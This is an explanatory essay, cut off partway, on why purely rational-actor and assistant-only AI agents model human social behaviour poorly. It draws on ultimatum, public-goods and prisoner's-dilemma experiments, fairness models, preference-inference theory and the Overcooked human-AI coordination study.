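# Why purely rational-actor and assistant-only AI agents fail to model human social behaviour

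## Two ways of designing agents, and what modelling people requires

An AI agent is a program that acts, observes the results and adjusts what it does next. Some agents play games, some answer questions or carry out tasks for a user, and a growing number stand in for people as simulated voters, customers or experimental subjects. Some agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes language-model agents that assist a user from those that interact with one another, sometimes in simulations of human behaviour.

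Most of these agents come from one of two designs. A rational-actor agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected payoff to itself, as many game-playing programs do. To make an assistant agent, developers take a language model that can already continue any text and train it further to give helpful, correct and agreeable answers. Critics hold that neither kind behaves as people do towards each other. People follow norms, which are patterns of behaviour that a community upholds through customary sanctions, ranging from a frown to a fine. They also quarrel, stay loyal when it no longer benefits them, and differ a good deal from one another.

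A restaurant bill illustrates the difference. Two friends, Ann and Ben, have dinner together every few weeks. Ann paid last time, and tonight the bill comes to $40.

A payoff maximiser in Ben's seat that cares about money and future dinners would treat Ann's earlier payment only as a clue to what she will do next, because that money is already spent. It would pay if paying tonight kept the dinners going and they were worth more than $40. If Ben were moving abroad in the morning, it would let Ann pay again. An assistant in the same seat would probably offer to pay, or suggest an even split and say something pleasant about fairness, and it might well do the same if Ann had dodged the last five bills.

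Between human friends, the usual answer is that it is Ben's turn. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses this example, along with rounds in a pub, to illustrate that what is appropriate between friends depends on what those friends have done before, and that one person's conduct can change it. Ben usually pays without working anything out. If he doesn't pay, Ann may let it pass once, joke about it the next time and then stop ringing. Other pairs keep no tally. The paper borrows the anthropologist Alan Fiske's distinction between "equality matching" relationships, where people keep the balance even, and "communal sharing" relationships, where nobody counts.

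### The rational-actor design

The maximiser's rule of choice comes from expected utility theory. A utility function *u* puts a number on every outcome *o*, a probability function gives the chance of each outcome for each act *a*, and the agent takes the act with the highest weighted sum:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

Suppose Ben values future dinners with Ann at 100 points and his money at one point per dollar. If he pays the $40 bill, he keeps the friendship and ends up with 100 − 40 = 60. If he leaves her the bill and there is a 30 per cent chance that she stops coming, he can expect 0.7 × 100 = 70, so he doesn't pay. At a 50 per cent risk he can expect only 50, so he pays. The switch comes at 40 per cent. Ben's decision therefore depends on the value he puts on the dinners and the risk of losing them, and someone else had to supply both numbers.

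The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents this rule as an account of how people should choose, and notes that classical economics often uses it to describe how they do choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes the same distinction for situations with several players. The critique concerns only the descriptive use, because an agent may choose perfectly well by its own standards and still behave nothing like a person.

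With several players, each one's payoff depends on what the others do. A best response is the action that pays a player most, given the others' actions, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. In symbols, no player *i* can gain by switching from the equilibrium strategy *s\*ᵢ* to some other strategy *sᵢ* while the others stay put:

*uᵢ*(*s\*ᵢ*, *s\*₋ᵢ*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*sᵢ*, *s\*₋ᵢ*)

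According to the reference article *Game Theory*, if players reach any other outcome, the theory can explain it only as someone choosing badly or misreading the situation.

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game goes back to work by Flood and Dresher in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences. The points below, with Ann's score first, are the usual ones and match those in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*.

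| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *q* be the probability that Ben cooperates. Ann expects 3*q* points from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* from defecting. Defecting therefore earns her 1 + *q* more, which is at least one point whatever she believes about Ben. The same is true for Ben, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the game. The game is an example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate.

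That result is for a single round. Suppose instead that after each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, and that Ben cooperates until Ann defects once, after which he always defects. If Ann keeps cooperating, she can expect 30 points in total (3 points a round for ten rounds on average). If she defects from the start, she can expect 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the nine or so that follow, 14 in all. A selfish agent that expects enough future rounds will therefore cooperate, so a payoff maximiser can take turns over dinner, but only while doing so gives it the higher expected total.

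Real games are often too large to solve on paper, so researchers often use self-play. The agent starts with roughly random moves and plays against, or alongside, copies of itself. After each batch of games, which can add up to millions, a learning algorithm makes the moves that led to higher payoffs more likely. The copies get the same update, so the agent always faces a partner of about its own skill. If training settles where neither copy could get a higher payoff by changing only its own strategy, the two are by definition in a Nash equilibrium.

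Self-play needs no data from human play, which saves the cost of collecting it, but also means that nothing in the procedure favours the way people happen to do things. This matters because many games have more than one equilibrium. Two copies of an agent that learn to drive on the left will never collide with each other, but that doesn't show what will happen when one of them meets a person who drives on the right.

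### The assistant design

An assistant acquires its habits in stages, and the stages reward different things.

Developers pretrain a base model by having it predict each next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. If a thousand stories describe a dinner like Ann and Ben's, and Ben pays in 700 of them and Ann in 300, the model gets the best average score by giving those endings probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for matching the spread of what people write, including sulks and meanness, though what people write about dinners may differ from what they do at them.

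Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to do what a user asks. The model is still scored on how well it predicts text, but the text now consists of these example answers, so it scores highly by writing like a competent and obliging respondent.

Training on human ratings changes how the model is scored. People compare answers and say which they prefer, developers fit a second model to those preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of such training as user engagement, but the training directly rewards the raters' approval. The arithmetic of the thousand stories no longer applies.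 If "split it evenly" scores 0.8 and "Ann should pay, she earns more" scores 0.6, then giving the first answer every time scores higher on average than any mixture of the two. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, which preserves some variety, but the training still favours the best-liked answer.

Reasoning training has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers and rewards it when the final answer is correct, typically on mathematics or programming problems that a computer can check. How people behave at dinner rarely has a right answer in that sense. The game in the table above does have a textbook answer, which is to defect, so a reasoning model may end up closer to the rational actor than to either Ann or Ben.

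### What "modelling people" can mean

Researchers judge whether an agent models human social behaviour by at least three different standards: whether it predicts what a given person will do, reproduces the distribution of behaviour in a population, or acts well with people.

A model can be better at predicting individuals yet worse at reproducing the population. Suppose it is the turn of each of 100 people to pay, and 60 pay while 40 find an excuse. A model that picks 60 of them at random and labels them "pays" matches the population exactly, but it is right about any given person only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that predicts "pays" for everybody is right about 60 of the 100, but it describes a population in which nobody avoids paying.

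Researchers do not always state which of these targets they have chosen. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing language models as simulators, measures behaviour at the group level. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes fidelity to a group from fidelity to an individual, and leaves open how to validate a model of one specific person. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) objects to checking simulations only in aggregate, because individual steps that no human would take can still produce a plausible total. This objection matters more when a simulation is used to explain why a group behaved as it did than when it is used only to forecast the total.

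Acting well with people doesn't always require behaving like them. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) argues that an agent which plays more like a human must be a better partner for humans, partly because people change their behaviour when they know they face a machine. This doesn't follow as a general rule. A faithful copy of Ann's most quarrelsome friend would be poor company for the evening, while a tactful machine that nobody could mistake for a person might be good company. The two abilities are still linked to the extent that a good partner needs some grasp of what the other person is likely to do. Artificial intelligence has long distinguished between systems meant to behave like humans and systems meant to behave rationally. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) repeats this textbook division and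 points out that the best behaviour is often not the most human one.

### The critique, and what it commits its supporters to

Critics argue that rational-actor agents leave out most of what drives people's social behaviour. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, describe rational choice as listing options, evaluating their consequences and taking the best, which an agent cannot do until a modeller has set its preferences. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) faults rational choice for overlooking habit, social convention and power. Vezhnevets and colleagues, who built a simulation library called Concordia, object that game theory requires the modeller to specify in advance how everyone's choices combine into payoffs, even when nobody knows. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) adds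 that utility functions presuppose a consistent ranking of preferences, which people often lack. Drawing on the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, Leibo, Vezhnevets and their co-authors would rather have an agent ask what a person like itself does in a situation like this.

Critics say assistant models are too uniform and too agreeable to simulate people well. *OdysSim* (2026) argues that training for helpfulness draws models into one overly agreeable manner of speaking. Naous, Laban and colleagues argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) that assistants simulate users poorly, since real users phrase things in their own way and often make only half an effort. Binz and colleagues report that post-training lowers behavioural fidelity, the closeness of a model's choices to recorded human ones. Leibo and colleagues (2024) complain that developers too often build for a single "universal"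 setting, in which the system talks like a corporate customer-service representative. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists the lack of variety between simulated individuals as one of the main criticisms of such simulations.

Both complaints apply only to agents that are purely rational actors or purely assistants. Economists can write a utility function that takes other people into account. Suppose Ann dislikes coming out ahead, and subtracts half a point for every point by which she beats Ben. Defecting against a cooperative Ben now gives her 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 she gets by cooperating. If Ben feels the same way, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, though mutual defection remains one too. These players still maximise, but they are no longer purely rational actors in the sense used here, because their payoffs include more than their own points.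 Agents with the extensions that *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (2021) mentions, such as empathy and risk aversion, aren't purely rational actors in this sense either. Nor are agents with Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, who take the first option that is good enough.

The problem with this way out is that a modeller who may add any term after seeing the data can fit almost anything. A taste for fairness should therefore be included only if the strength that fits one game also predicts behaviour in another. Some critics go much further than saying that purely rational-actor agents fail. In the 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues reject maximisation as the basis of human choice. They grant that incentives plainly affect people, but argue that their own theory explains those effects more simply. Even if selfish agents failed every test, that would not prove this broader claim. Vezhnevets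 and colleagues also acknowledge that game theory has had many successes, so anyone making the narrower critique has to show where selfish maximisation fails.

Applied to assistants, "only" limits the critique to models whose post-training aimed at helpfulness, correctness and approval. The critique does not cover base models, or models that developers train further on records of human conduct, as both *OdysSim* and Naous and colleagues propose. Persona prompts, which describe a person so that the model will answer as that person would, are a harder case. An assistant told to be Ben, who is careful with money and still cross about last month, has had no further training, so it is still an assistant. If the instructions were enough to make it behave like Ben, this half of the critique would be wrong.

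## People in bargaining and public-goods experiments

The best-known evidence against selfish maximisation comes from laboratory games that people play for real money. The games are simple enough that an experimenter can work out what a selfish player would do and compare it with what people did.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. Both get the proposed shares if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. Suppose Ann has $10 to divide and offers Ben $1. If Ben cares only about his own money, he accepts, because $1 is more than nothing. If Ann is just as selfish and foresees this, she offers him the smallest possible amount above zero.

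Nash equilibrium alone doesn't give this prediction. If Ben plans to refuse anything under $5 and Ann offers $5, neither can gain by changing plans alone, so the even split is an equilibrium too. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that the same is true of every other division. Game theorists narrow these down by requiring subgame perfection, which means that Ben's plan must be a best response to every offer Ann could make, including those she never makes. A selfish Ben would accept $1 rather than get nothing, so his plan to refuse anything under $5 fails this requirement.

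Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982. The figures here come from *Bargaining experiments*, a set of lecture slides by Falk. Twenty-one proposers divided sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. They offered 37 per cent on average, and seven of them offered exactly half. When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, and responders refused five of the 21 offers, leaving those proposers with nothing. A little experience had moved proposers towards the selfish prediction, but their offers were still far above it.

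Thousands of later experiments have used the game or some extension of it. According to Güth and Kocher, proposers in the standard version offer around 40 to 50 per cent on average, responders almost always accept such offers, and acceptance falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20 per cent. The refusals are harder to square with selfishness than the generous offers are, because a responder who turns down $2 in a single anonymous game has no selfish reason to do so. A selfish proposer may offer $4 to avoid a refusal, and offers of 40 or 50 per cent do earn proposers the most, given how often people refuse.

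Variants of the game suggest that much of the proposers' generosity comes from fear of being refused. In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse the offer. Falk reports that the most common offer then falls to zero, though a second cluster of people still gives half. In the impunity game, which Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick tested in 1995, a responder who refuses loses only his own share, and the proposer keeps hers. Proposers made the selfish offer every time in the last five rounds.

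Defenders of the standard theory replied early on. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton (1985) had a proposer offer a share of 100 pence to a responder, who could refuse and propose a division of only 25 pence instead. A selfish proposer would therefore offer about 25 pence, the most the responder could get by refusing. The most common first offer was 50 pence, but when the responders became proposers in a second game, their most common offer was 25. The theory seemed to work once people had seen the game from the other side. However, the instructions had asked subjects to do the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings, and an offer of 25 per cent is not outrageously low. Güth and Reinhard Tietz repeated the test with a sum that shrank to a tenth, which made the selfish offer about 10 per cent. Their subjects offered 24 per cent on the first trial and 33 on the second, moving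 further from the prediction.

The rational-actor prediction has also failed at higher stakes. Lisa Cameron ran the ultimatum game in Indonesia with stakes of up to about $100, when annual income per person there was about $670, and offers did not fall towards the selfish minimum. In an American experiment with $100 to divide, some responders turned down offers as high as $30.

How people get the money affects what they offer. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much as responders and offered roughly a third of the money, rarely half. Competition changes behaviour even more. Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth (1992) had nine proposers each offer one responder a share of $10, and the responder could accept only the highest offer. Selfish players should bid each other up to $9.95 or $10. Offers averaged $8.90 from the start, and play quickly reached the predicted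 outcome. The selfish model can therefore predict behaviour correctly in a market but not when two people divide $10, even when the same sort of people play both games.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

Nearly all of these subjects were university students. In 2001 Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, reported games from 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, among them foragers, herders and slash-and-burn farmers. The sum to divide was worth a day or two's wages, most subjects played anonymously, and the researchers left out anyone who seemed not to grasp the rules. The selfish prediction was the same everywhere. Average offers in industrial societies are close to 44 per cent, but here they ran from 26 per cent to 58 per cent. Some of the groups show how differently people could depart from the prediction:

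| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Ache, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

None of these groups fits the selfish model as both proposers and responders. Machiguenga responders accepted almost any offer, as selfish players would, but the proposers still offered a quarter of the money. Hadza proposers came close to the offer that would have earned them the most, but Hadza responders turned down a good deal of money. Ache responders refused nothing, yet 94 per cent of Ache proposers offered more than 40 per cent. These high offers don't quite prove generosity, because an Ache proposer new to the game couldn't have known that nobody would refuse.

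Age, sex and relative wealth did not predict what individuals offered. The researchers ranked the societies by how much people rely on markets and by how much they gain from working together. These two rankings accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers. However, this result rests on a small number of societies and on the researchers' own rankings.

Henrich and colleagues suggest that people compared the game to familiar situations. Among the Au and Gnau, a large unsolicited gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, and responders there refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. Ache hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to find and share. The Orma of Kenya played a game about contributing to a common pool. They soon named it after *harambee*, their village collections for schools and roads, and gave 58 per cent of their stake. These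 explanations came after the results, so they are weaker evidence than the offers themselves, but they suggest why a single fixed taste for fairness might not be enough to explain how people played.

### Paying to punish

A public-goods game is a social dilemma for several players. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens a round. A player could keep the tokens or put some into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token put in. A player *i* who contributes *gᵢ* earns

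πᵢ = 20 − *gᵢ* + 0.4 × (*g₁* + *g₂* + *g₃* + *g₄*)

A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it and 0.4 to one who contributes it, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Each contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group. If all four players contribute everything, they earn 32 each, and if nobody contributes, they earn 20 each. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

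For ten of the rounds, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could then assign them punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The punisher paid one token to assign one point, four tokens for three points and 30 for ten. Three points would cut the free rider's 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 from contributing. But a selfish player wouldn't pay to punish, since punishing the free rider wouldn't get any tokens back. Selfish players would all know this, so the option to punish shouldn't change what they contribute.

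It made a large one. In the longer working paper of the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) give the average contributions of their 112 students, out of 20 tokens:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

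The players knew which round was the last, so nobody had a reason to cooperate in it for the sake of later rounds of that game. Even so, 82.5 per cent of those in fixed groups contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. Players in fixed groups whose contributions fell 14 or more tokens short of the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to cut their earnings for the round by about two-thirds.

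Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, suggest that contributions decline without punishment because many people will contribute if others do, but want to give a little less than the others. If a group has enough of these people, the average contribution falls even though nobody set out to give nothing. The decline therefore need not mean that people are slowly learning to be selfish.

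Fehr and Gächter's next study, *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), tested cooperation among 240 strangers, no two of whom met more than once. Each unit that a punisher spent took three from the target. Selfish players would again be expected to contribute nothing and punish no one. Yet 84 per cent of the subjects punished someone at least once in six rounds, and in about three-quarters of the punishments an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. When Özgür Gürerk and colleagues later let people choose between groups, most ended up in the one that allowed punishment.

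Some people also punish those who contribute as much as they do, or more. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, 2008) reports a ten-round version of the game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. The stakes and the prediction for selfish players were similar to those in the earlier experiments. In some cities, players spent a good deal on this kind of punishment, which was rare in Boston and common in Athens and Muscat. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. An agent that had learned from the Zurich experiments that people punish free riders would have predicted behaviour in Boston correctly but made large errors in Athens.

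### Putting fairness into the utility function

Henrich and colleagues did not tell economists to give up on rational actors. They wanted to change what the actors care about. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, had already made the best-known attempt. For two people, where *x* is a player's own money and *y* the other's, their utility function is

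*U* = *x* − *a* · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The weight *a* measures envy, or how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and *b* measures guilt, or how much the player dislikes having more. Economists call this dislike of unequal payoffs inequity aversion. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is no larger than *a* and is below 1.

Suppose Ann has $10 to divide and offers Ben *s*, which is less than half. If he accepts, Ann gets 10 − *s* and is ahead by 10 − 2*s*, so his utility is *s* − *a*(10 − 2*s*). If he refuses, both have nothing and his utility is 0. He therefore refuses whenever

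*s* < 10*a* / (1 + 2*a*)

With *a* = 0.5, Ben refuses anything below $2.50, and with *a* = 1, anything below $3.33. The threshold never goes above $5, so he accepts an even split however envious he is.

The same weights can also produce results that look selfish. When nine proposers bid for one responder, a fair-minded proposer can't bring about an even split, because someone else will offer more and take the deal. Even an envious player can then do no better than outbid the rest. Fehr and Schmidt show that in public-goods games, a few selfish players can destroy cooperation in a mostly fair-minded group. If players can punish one another, however, even a fair-minded minority can enforce full cooperation.

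Fehr and Schmidt tried to avoid fitting new weights to each game afterwards. They used ultimatum results to choose one distribution of envy weights, then applied it to other games. The distribution gives 30 per cent of people a weight of 0, 30 per cent a weight of 0.5, 30 per cent a weight of 1 and 10 per cent a weight of 4. This predicts that 70 per cent of responders will refuse $2 out of $10, 40 per cent will refuse $3 and 10 per cent will refuse $4. Henrich and colleagues report that responders in industrial societies refuse offers below 20 per cent between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, so the first figure is somewhat high.

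Binmore and Shaked objected in 2010 that the ultimatum data were too coarse to determine these weights, and that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the numbers in later papers. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had used one distribution throughout the 1999 paper, and that the later distribution was a simplification. Their reply seems fair about the 1999 paper, but some of that paper's games are weak tests. When nine proposers compete, selfish and fair-minded players behave the same way, so a correct prediction doesn't support one account over the other.

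The theory fits other games less well. Fehr and Schmidt gave 40 per cent of people a guilt weight of 0.6. Anyone with a weight above 0.5 would rather split evenly than keep more, whether or not the responder can retaliate. Yet in the impunity game, where responders could not retaliate, none of the later offers was an even split. The formula also cannot explain why Au and Gnau responders refused more than half, since anyone with a guilt weight below 1 would rather accept than have both players get nothing. It doesn't explain why low contributors punish cooperators either. A high contributor ends the round with less than a low contributor in the same group, so a low contributor who punishes her pays to widen a gap that, on this theory, he already dislikes.

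Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann (2011) had the same people play four games to test whether the weights they put on inequality carry over from one game to another. Inequity aversion predicted the group's overall behaviour reasonably well but individuals' behaviour less well, so it is useful for forecasting totals and much less useful for simulating a particular person.

Leibo and colleagues (2026) object to Fehr and Schmidt's approach for the same reason they object to rational choice, and add that small changes in the numbers a modeller supplies can alter the results dramatically. (They also argue that rationality is itself a norm.) To account for the Au and Gnau, for example, a modeller could add a term for the burden of a large gift, but would first have to learn about gifts in Papua New Guinea.

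### Limited reasoning and noise

Another defence keeps the selfish goals but relaxes the assumption that people calculate perfectly. In level-k models, players reason to different depths. A level-0 player follows some simple rule or chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. Suppose everyone in a room picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players pick about 33 and level-2 players about 22. Repeating this reasoning without end leads to 0, which few people pick on a first try.

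Some direct evidence suggests that people reason only a few steps ahead in bargaining. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment with several rounds of offers, in which subjects had to look up how much money would be left in later rounds. Many made their early offers without checking, so they can't have worked backwards from the end. But limited depth of reasoning doesn't explain why people refuse low offers. Ben can see that $2 is more than nothing without thinking about Ann's reasoning, so a level-1 player would accept. In a public-goods game, too, keeping the tokens earns a player more whatever the others do, so a selfish level-1 player would keep them.

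Quantal response models add noise. People choose better actions more often, but not always, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual version, a selfish responder accepts an offer *s* with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ*s*))

where λ measures how sensitive the player is to money. At λ = 0 the responder tosses a coin, and as λ grows the mistakes disappear. This explains why people refuse small offers more often than large ones, since refusing a small offer costs less. But for any positive offer the probability of accepting is never below one half. Most responders refuse very low offers, so selfishness with noise is not enough. Güth and Kocher reach the same verdict, that rational mistakes can't account for such high refusal rates.

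Noise explains contributions better. Nobody can contribute less than zero, so mistakes by selfish players can only raise the average. That might explain part of the 1.9 tokens that strangers gave in their last round without punishment. It can't explain why four-fifths of the players in fixed groups gave everything when punishment was possible. A model that combines noise with inequity aversion fits better than either alone, but it includes a fairness term.

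### Reasoning about what both would agree to

Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, argues in *How could we make a social robot* (2023) that people imagine what they would agree to if they could stop and negotiate, and then act on that agreement. He calls this virtual bargaining. In his account, it replaces the question of which choice would benefit them most given what the others will do.

In his example, a woman at a crowded conference sees a colleague arrive, points to her own name badge and gestures across the room. The colleague understands that the registration desk is over there. If the colleague has already registered, she might hold up her conference pack, because ignoring the gesture would be rude. They have not negotiated what the gesture means, but both know what they would have agreed. In an empty room with the desk in plain view, the same gesture would look like an order to go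 and register.

Under this idea, two players in the ultimatum game with equal claims to $10 would probably agree on $5 each. A standard bargaining rule from the mathematician John Nash also gives $5, because it picks the split that maximises the product of the two gains, *s* × (10 − *s*). If Ann offers Ben $1, she has broken an agreement that both could see, so his refusal makes sense as a protest. The idea also fits the auctioned roles, since proposers who had paid more could claim more.

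The bargain is hard to predict before seeing the behaviour. An even split doesn't account for offers of 26 per cent among the Machiguenga or 58 per cent among the Lamelara whale hunters of Indonesia. Chater allows past agreements to act as precedents for new ones, so different histories could produce different bargains, but a modeller would need to know those histories. He acknowledges that game theory doesn't yet have a deep enough theory of bargaining for his purpose, and that it is unclear how people with conflicting interests would all imagine the same deal.

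### Preferences or mistakes?

These disputes share an underlying problem that more experiments of the same kind can't solve. When Ben refuses $2, inequity aversion explains the refusal as what he wants, while quantal response explains it as partly a mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved that we can't decide between such accounts from behaviour alone.

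Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which describes what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). They show that for any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. Ben would refuse the same offers if he wanted fairness and planned perfectly, if he wanted only money but planned badly when insulted, or if he hated fairness and reliably chose whatever he liked least.

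Preferring the simplest explanation won't pick out a sensible account of Ben over absurd ones like the last. The second half of the result is that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. "Ben wants to do whatever he does, and does it perfectly" takes hardly more words than a description of his behaviour, while a realistic account of his wants and his particular weaknesses takes many more. An observer therefore needs some further assumption about what counts as a mistake.

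Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that learn what people want by watching them. Their result matters little for predicting Ben's next refusal in the same game, because every explanation of his behaviour leads to the same prediction. It matters more when the circumstances change. A Ben who loses his temper might accept $2 tomorrow morning, while a Ben who values fairness would not. Even that test assumes that the calm choice is the one he really wants. Asking people helps, but it also relies on an assumption. Henrich and colleagues note that people who refuse money typically tell interviewers that they had other goals, not that they made an error. Most of us would reasonably believe them, but we would still be assuming that people can report their own goals correctly.

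### Unfair offers from an AI

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), by Suhas Vijayakumar, Yuna Yang and David DeFranza, suggests that people can respond differently to the same offer when they think it comes from a machine. A BlueSky Education press release presented the finding as a sign of more rational decision-making. The researchers recruited 630 people online and analysed the answers of 626. Each participant learned that another player would divide $1. Some believed that the player was a person and others that it was a recently developed AI, but everyone saw the same offer of 10 cents for themselves and 90 for the other player.

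Of those who thought they faced a person, 37.5 per cent accepted, compared with 49.2 per cent of those who thought they faced an AI. The first figure is too low for selfishness with noise, which predicts acceptance at least half the time. Inequity aversion has trouble explaining the gap, because the sums of money were identical. Nor can the theory assume that people feel no envy at all over a machine's 90 cents, because then everyone who thought they faced an AI should have accepted, and about half refused.

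Vijayakumar and his co-authors think participants accepted more often because people see AI as driven by reason and adjust their style to match. Participants rated the AI as more reason-driven, but only after deciding, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. The researchers accept that they can't rule out other explanations, such as people expecting less fairness from a machine or feeling less need to punish it. They also warn that the effect could reverse in a prisoner's dilemma, where someone who expects a machine to maximise its payoff may expect it to defect.

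People don't always become calculating when an AI is involved. *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* reports three ultimatum experiments in which participants knew that their decisions would teach an AI how to respond to proposals. They rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them more money, both then and later.

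## Overcooked: game-trained agents with human partners

In the bargaining games, one player could gain at another's expense. When two players always receive the same score, a payoff maximiser has the same goal as its partner. If such an agent still plays badly with people, selfishness can't be the reason.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues ran this test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The rules are easy to learn, but the players also have to coordinate, because the other cook may be blocking the way or fetching the same dish.

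### An opponent's mistakes and a partner's mistakes

By 2019, agents trained by self-play had done well against human experts at Go and at Dota, a team battle game. Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play worked because these games were competitive. A small game, adapted from an illustration in their paper, shows why competition might matter. The agent goes left or right, Ben sees its choice, and then he goes left or right.

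| | Ben goes left | Ben goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes left** | 1 | 8 |
| **Agent goes right** | 3 | 7 |

If the game is zero-sum, Ben loses whatever the agent wins, so a careful Ben picks the smaller number in each row. The agent can therefore expect 1 from going left and 3 from going right, so it goes right. If Ben makes a mistake, the agent gets 7 instead of 3.

Now suppose both players receive the number in the table. Ben picks the larger number if he is careful, so an agent that expects no mistakes goes left for 8 rather than right for 7. If Ben makes a mistake this time, they both get 1, the worst result in the table.

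If Ben slips with probability *e*, going left earns 8 − 7*e* on average and going right earns 7 − 4*e*, so going right is better when *e* is above one third. An agent trained in self-play has no chance to learn this, because by the end of training its partner is a copy of itself that hardly ever slips.

The zero-sum result holds generally for two players. Let *v* be what the agent gets when both sides play an equilibrium. Ben's best reply to the agent's equilibrium strategy *s\** holds it to *v*, so any other strategy *t* of his gives the agent at least as much:

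*u*(*s\**, *t*) ≥ *v* for every *t*

A cooperative game offers no such guarantee. Even in a zero-sum game, the guarantee covers only an agent that has reached an equilibrium strategy. A program can still play badly in a position that never came up in training.

Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. In a ring-shaped kitchen, two cooks might score 10 if both walk clockwise, 10 if both walk anticlockwise and 0 if they keep colliding. An agent that always walked clockwise with copies of itself will average 5 with people who pick each direction half the time. The two drivers in the first section face the same problem. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium strategy for one side gives the same result against any equilibrium strategy for the other.

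### Sixty people in five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues built five kitchens. In Cramped Room the cooks easily bump into each other, and in Coordination Ring they have to agree on a direction. Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook closer to different equipment, so they do best by taking different jobs. Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

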